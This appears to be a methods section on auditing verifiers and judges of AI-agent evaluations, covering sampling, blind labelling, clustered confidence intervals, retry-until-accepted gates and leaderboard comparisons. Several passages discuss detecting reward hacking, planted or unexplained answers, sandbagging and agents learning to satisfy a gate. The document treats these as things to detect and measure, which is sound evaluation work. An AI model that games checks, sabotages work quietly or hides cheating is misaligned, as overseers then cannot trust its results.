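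The test data may also make reviewers look better than they are. Hall and Thompson reused transcripts from MALT, which METR (2025) built from its own evaluations. METR found the natural cases of reward hacking through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification. Cases that these methods missed aren't in the data, and they may also be harder for a model to recognize. METR warns that the frequency of bad behavior in MALT doesn't show how common it is in practice. It also estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 runs presumed clean (almost 500) have the wrong label, so it tested reviewers only on runs that people had checked. The sandbagging cases came mostly from models that had been told to sabotage their work, which may be easier to detect than sabotage that an agent tries to hide.

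Auditors can partly test for missed cases by planting errors in runs that the reviewer has cleared. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, researchers checked by hand all 63 runs by two models that their detector had flagged for reward hacking, and confirmed every verdict. They then inserted the right answer into runs that the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing in the trace explained where the answer came from, and only 2 of 45 in which the agent's code had produced it. This is good evidence about one kind of cheating, but checking for other kinds would require a large random sample of cleared runs.

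Some violations don't appear in any single trace, for example when a user splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that a judge reading one trace at a time misses these violations. A person reading randomly chosen traces misses them too. An audit for them would have to draw users or projects at random and read all of each one's traces together.

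### Labelling without knowing the verdict

Good sampling doesn't help if the verifier influences the labels. Annotators should record their own verdict before they see the verifier's verdict or the agent's name. They also shouldn't know which group a run came from, since someone who knows that a run is disputed will expect to find errors. For the quiet replacements, Adeniji and colleagues hid the flags and shuffled flagged and unflagged events together.

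Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, and the report should state how well they agreed before discussing their labels. In the same study, the annotators agreed 32 times out of 35 about which value the agent had gone on to use. They agreed only 24 times out of 42 about whether the agent had made a quiet replacement, because the definition was unclear. By one annotator's labels, the program missed 10 quiet replacements, but in 8 of these the agent had repeated the same calculation, which the definition excludes. Leaving those 8 out raises the share that the program caught from 50% to 83%. Labelling a few dozen runs as a trial could have exposed the disagreement before the main audit.

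Annotators also need a way to answer "can't tell". One of the two gave no usable answer for 13 of the 60 events, and the other for 5. Dropping such cases assumes that they resemble the rest, so it is safer to also report the result with all of them counted one way, and then with all of them counted the other way.

A third person can then settle the disagreements, ideally after reading both annotators' reasons but still without seeing the verifier's verdict. This person needs to review every run that either annotator called wrong, mixed with a random share of the runs that both called correct. In the worked example, annotators who mistakenly fail 1% of good runs would add about two false errors to the 200 labels from the largest group. Each label counts as 35 runs, so the estimate would rise by about 70 wrong runs, a third of the group's total. Reviewing every reported error would remove those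 mistakes, but reviewing only the reported errors would miss any wrong runs that both annotators had passed, and the estimate would then tend to be too low.

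## How to combine verdicts over cases, repeats and rounds

Evaluators can collect more verdicts by adding cases, running the same cases again, or asking the verifier to judge the same output again. A second verdict on the same output usually adds far less information than a verdict on a new case, and sometimes adds none. Software that treats every verdict alike will still report a narrower interval, whichever method is used.

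### What each kind of repetition can reduce

Suppose an evaluator has $n$ cases, runs the agent $m$ times on each and gets $r$ verdicts on each run. Let $B$ be the variance between cases, $W$ the variance between runs of one case and $V$ the variance between verdicts on one run. The variance of the average acceptance rate is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(B+\frac{W}{m}+\frac{V}{mr}\right).$$

Adding cases shrinks all three terms, adding runs shrinks the last two, and adding verdicts shrinks only the last. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which introduced much of this analysis for language models, gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions instead takes the same number of runs and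 cuts the variance by half.

Miller also warns against lowering the model's randomness setting to make repeats agree. In a similar example, a model that always gives its likelier answer no longer varies between repeats, but the variance between questions triples. The result is no more precise than a single run at the normal setting, and more repeats can't improve it.

None of this removes a steady bias, because the formula describes only random variation. Im's judge repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly and still accepted most of the wrong runs. A majority vote over repeated calls doesn't reliably remove the bias either. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right about a particular run, a majority of three independent calls is right 78% of the time, but if its chance is 30%, the majority is right only 22% of the time. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting can therefore increase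 or reduce the overall bias.

The need for more cases also depends on whether the result is meant to apply beyond the cases tested. A report from the US standards agency NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all questions of that type. For benchmark accuracy, $B$ drops out of the formula because the cases are fixed. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran one agent three times on 26 engineering tasks. With the tasks held fixed, the interval for its average score was only 0.305 to 0.326, but this doesn't account for how the score might change with other tasks.

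### What 2,160 runs are worth

Runs of one case tend to succeed or fail together. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures this as the share of the total variance that lies between cases. With $m$ runs per case, the variance of the average is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the *design effect*:

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the effective number of independent runs. The same formula gives the effective number of votes in a panel of judges.

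Im's 2,160 runs cover 90 cases with 24 runs each. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the design effect would be 12.5, and the runs would carry about as much information as 173 independent ones. The table uses the same hypothetical $\rho$ and an acceptance rate of 50%.

| Design | Total runs | Worth in independent runs | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cases, 1 run each | 90 | 90 | ±10.3 points |
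| 90 cases, 3 runs each | 270 | 135 | ±8.4 points |
| 90 cases, 24 runs each | 2,160 | 173 | ±7.5 points |
| 90 cases, unlimited runs | unlimited | 180 | ±7.3 points |
| 720 cases, 3 runs each | 2,160 | 1,080 | ±3.0 points |

Treating the 2,160 runs of 90 cases as independent would give an interval of ±2.1 points, less than a third as wide as it should be.

In practice, $\rho$ varies a lot, so evaluators have to measure it. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) found correlations of 0.37 to 0.55 for the cost of repeated agent runs, so its 712 runs gave only as much information as about 38 to 45 independent runs. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), ten runs on each of 36 facts had a correlation of only 0.077, so the 360 runs were equivalent to about 213 independent ones. The mathematics checker described earlier made errors with a correlation of 0.53 on answers to the same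 question, so eight answers to one question give about as much information about its error rate as 1.7 independent answers.

A single misunderstanding can produce many of the errors in a study. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents wrote computer models of factories, and a program checked that the models built and ran. The program accepted all 30 of the wrong models it checked. Fifteen of these had the same mistake on the same task: the agent stopped two machines for the operator's break but left the operator marked as busy. Treating these 15 as independent evidence about the check would greatly overstate the precision of the result.

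### Resampling whole cases

A *cluster bootstrap* produces an interval that allows for these similarities:

1. Draw 90 cases at random from the 90 available, allowing repeats, and take all the runs of each case drawn.
2. Calculate the summary of interest from those runs.
3. Do this several thousand times.
4. Use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The bootstrap works for almost any summary, including a false acceptance rate, where the number of wrong runs varies from case to case. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) used it to compare how often two verifiers passed bad work. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* prefers the bootstrap to the design effect, which it treats as a rule of thumb for planning. The bootstrap is unreliable with only a handful of cases, because it can only resample the cases in the data.

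For a simple average, Miller gives a formula that needs no resampling. If $y_{ci}$ is the result of run $i$ of case $c$, $\bar y$ the overall average and $N$ the number of runs, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (y_{ci}-\bar y)\Big)^2}.$$

The clustered standard error adds up the differences from the average within each case before squaring them, so the interval widens when all the runs of a case lie on the same side of the average. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

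A *multilevel model* estimates the difficulty of each case and the ability of each agent together. It is worth using when several agents have attempted the same cases with few runs each, or when cases also belong to larger groups. Keller and colleagues applied such models to 22 language models on three benchmarks and got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages gave. Multilevel models require extra assumptions, for instance about how difficulty varies between cases. With one agent and plenty of cases, resampling is simpler and usually good enough.

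Multilevel models can also show where the variation comes from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which AI models averaged about 83%. On one set, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, their answers to the same question varied more, so extra repeats would help more there.

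Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this approach to about 30,000 agent runs. They asked how reliably a leaderboard ranks the underlying models, regardless of the *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools) each one runs in. Most of the nine main benchmarks used only two scaffolds. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the ranking's reliability (on a scale from 0 to 1) by at most about 0.10, because more tasks don't show how a model would do with other scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. By the same reasoning, adding cases can't average out the peculiarities of a single verifier.

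### Four summaries of the same runs

In this invented example, an agent runs each of five cases ten times. The verifier accepts every correct run and some of the wrong ones.

| Case | Correct runs | Wrong runs | Wrong runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 4 |

The *pooled* false acceptance rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Case E pulls this rate down because it contributes half of the wrong runs and the verifier catches all of them. The *mean of the case rates*, which gives equal weight to every case that has a wrong run, is 42.5% (the average of 100%, 50%, 20% and 0%), but the 100% comes from a single wrong run.

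The *share of cases with any wrong acceptance* is 3 out of 5, or 60%. This figure suits a safety review, where one bad acceptance may cause harm, but it rises with the number of repeats. A case with a 2% chance of a wrong acceptance per run has a 6% chance of at least one in 3 runs and a 38% chance in 24 runs. Reports therefore also need to give the number of repeats and the pooled count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a developer's safety report that listed 4 of 328 prompts as flagged, although the model had answered each prompt five times. If one bad answer was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per answer could be from 0.2% to 1.2%.

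*Success on all $k$ repeats*, often written Pass^k, measures whether an agent is dependable. If a case has $x$ successes in $m$ runs, the chance that $k$ runs drawn from them all succeeded is

$$\binom{x}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k},$$

and the summary is the average over cases. For three repeats, it is 39% in the example. Cubing the overall success rate of 60% would give 22%, which is too low because successes are concentrated in a few cases. By the verifier's verdicts, the figure is 53%. The wrong acceptances inflate the ordinary success rate by only 8 points, from 60% to 68%, but they inflate success on three repeats by 14.

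Raising each case's observed success rate to the power $k$ gives, on average, too high an estimate of the chance that $k$ runs all succeed, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. For example, if a case has a 50% chance of success, two runs both succeed 25% of the time. After two runs, the observed rate is 0%, 50% or 100%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The square of that rate averages 37.5%.

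The unbiased formula needs at least $k$ runs per case. To estimate streaks longer than the number of runs, Tironi and colleagues fit a curve to the distribution of success rates across cases. This reduced the average error from 12.0 to 4.9 percentage points when they estimated the chance of 60 successes in a row from ten runs per question. The method can't make up for a shortage of cases, and with 30 questions and five runs each, the intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. The tests used mathematics and science questions, not agents' tasks.

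### Submitting work until the verifier accepts it

Inside a run, an agent may keep revising its work until a gate accepts it. Suppose the agent can't solve a case, and the gate has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong attempt. The chance that it accepts at least one of ten attempts is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

Let $u$ be the share of cases that the agent can't solve, and suppose for simplicity that it always solves the others. With sensitivity $s$, false acceptance rate $f$ and up to $K$ attempts, a share $u[1-(1-f)^K]$ of all cases end with a wrong output returned, and a share $(1-u)[1-(1-s)^K]$ end with a correct one. The share of returned outputs that are wrong is therefore

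$$\frac{u\,[1-(1-f)^K]}{u\,[1-(1-f)^K]+(1-u)\,[1-(1-s)^K]}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, of which the agent can't solve 200, with a sensitivity of 90%.

| Attempts allowed | Correct outputs returned | Wrong outputs returned | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 799 | 29 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 800 | 80 | 9.1% |
| 50 | 800 | 185 | 18.8% |
| Unlimited | 800 | 200 | 20% |

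The first few retries mostly recover good work that the gate wrongly rejected, but later retries return almost only wrong outputs. With unlimited attempts, the gate no longer keeps anything out. If a wrong output does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit here is two attempts.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) introduced the argument that false acceptances limit the accuracy resampling can reach. They sampled programs from language models until one passed a benchmark's original tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of tests. Drawing more samples can't make a passing program more likely to be correct, so accuracy has a ceiling regardless of computing power. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed, and many of these models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however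 many attempts they made. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero. The models are old, but the argument applies to any verifier that makes false acceptances.

The 40% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the gate always accepts wrong work on 5% of cases and never on the rest, ten attempts are no riskier than one. Correlated errors therefore reduce the risk from repeated attempts, although they also reduce the benefit of requiring several checks to all accept. The risk could exceed 40% if the agent learns from each rejection how to satisfy the gate.

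Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, propose a rule for when such a loop may return its output:

1. Collect wrong outputs from earlier tasks that nevertheless scored well with the verifier.
2. In each round, find what share of them scored at least as high as the new output.
3. Convert that share into a number that is large when the share is small, and multiply it by the numbers from earlier rounds.
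4. Return the output when the product reaches a threshold, which is 10 if the loop may return something on at most 10% of the tasks it can't solve. If the rounds run out first, return nothing.

The product works like the gambler's money in a confidence sequence, so checking it every round doesn't increase the risk. In one test, a small model made ten attempts at each of 178 short programming tasks. The verifier scored each program by the share of 30 tests it passed, and 70 hidden tests determined which programs were correct. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

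| Rule for returning a program | Programs returned | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model seems confident | 139 | 37 (27%) |
| Score is high and stable | 145 | 11 (8%) |
| One round with strong enough evidence, 20% limit | 149 | 6 (4%) |
| Accumulated evidence, 20% limit | 120 | 1 (1%) |
| Accumulated evidence, 10% limit | 114 | 0 |

The strictest rule returned six fewer wrong programs than the one-round rule, but also 29 fewer correct ones. It is therefore worth using only if a wrong program does at least about five times as much harm as a correct one does good.

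Its guarantee also assumes that, on tasks the loop can't solve, an output is no more likely to score well than the collected wrong ones, whatever happened in earlier rounds. This assumption can easily fail, because an agent may submit much the same wrong program every time. On one task, the program was wrong in all ten rounds but scored 0.967 each time, and the product rose to 5.5. That is above the threshold of 5 for a 20% limit, and four more rounds at the same pace would have taken it past 10.

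### Runs that never reached the verifier

*TeamBench* showed how much missing verdicts can change a verifier's error rates. Missing verdicts can also make one agent look worse than another. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-examined airline results on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which had run nine models in two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was written for the airline benchmark, and the Generalist for many kinds of task. On tasks that use the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower.

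The benchmark grades a run only if the agent hands the customer to a person or the simulated customer ends the conversation. The Generalist often sent a closing message and stopped, so neither happened. The benchmark graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but 51% of the Generalist's, and HAL stored the ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded those runs under the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap between the two agents disappeared.

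Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, which a run passes if it leaves the database unchanged. This test is lenient, but it was equally lenient for Tool-Calling. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score still rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 of the newly passing runs contained the required change. HAL's maintainers confirmed the fault and now describe the Generalist's published scores as a lower bound.

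Liu's main remedy is to print the share of runs graded next to each success rate. "30%, with 51% graded" would have warned readers that about half the runs had no verdict. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) does this, and reports that all 16 of its evaluations have verdicts on all 555 tasks. The reason for a missing verdict also matters. For ReviveBench, Liu and colleagues excluded 37 runs that had ended in network or quota errors and counted them separately. This is fair if the errors were unrelated to the agent, but a run that runs out of time should count as a failure.

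Reporting mistakes can also hide failures. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a summary left out one of the rules being scored, so it showed zeros for a violation that occurred in 17 of 20 runs.

A new version of a verifier can also change the scores of unchanged runs. Liu re-graded stored τ²-bench runs with several versions of the benchmark's software. An announced correction to the banking tasks moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 airline tasks reversed 77 of 800 verdicts. In telecom, the new software misread four files and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. The scores for those files fell by 59 to 82 points, with no error message.

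Evaluators should store the verifier's version with each verdict. *CXBench* (2026) distinguishes between rerunning a task, regrading a recorded trace and recalculating a table from saved verdicts. To measure the effect of a new verifier, an evaluator should grade the same traces with both versions and publish the verdicts that changed. Rerunning the agents would mix the effect of the new verifier with variation in the agents' behavior.

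### Comparing agents

When two agents attempt the same cases, the evaluator should subtract their results case by case before calculating a confidence interval. Hard cases tend to lower both scores, and subtraction removes that shared variation. If each agent's score has a standard error of 3 points and their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3 points, compared with 4.2 if the evaluator ignores the pairing.

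A leaderboard compares many pairs of agents, and some will seem to differ by chance. Eight agents make 28 pairs, so separate tests at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false differences on average if all the agents were equally good. Holm's method, a standard correction, requires stronger evidence for each pair so that the chance of even one false difference stays below 5%.

Ameur and colleagues then give each agent a *rank set*, the range of ranks it could hold given the evidence. If there are $K$ agents, an agent's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of agents shown to be better than it, and its worst is $K$ minus the number shown to be worse. Suppose four agents score 62%, 60%, 57% and 41%, and the tests show only that the last is worse than the other three. The first three all get the rank set 1 to 3, and the last gets 4. An ordinary leaderboard would rank the 62% agent first, although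 the tests don't show that it is better than the next two.

Rank sets can also allow for a verifier whose bias is known only within limits. Each agent then gets an interval wide enough to cover the possible bias, and the evaluator ranks one agent above another only if their intervals don't overlap.

These methods still fail if the tests treat related cases as independent. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good coding agents on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software repositories. Tasks from one repository tend to suit the same agents, so an agent can score higher through luck on a few repositories. Tests that treated all 400 tasks as independent found at least one false difference in 18.8% of the simulations, compared with 3.5% when each repository was treated as a single unit.
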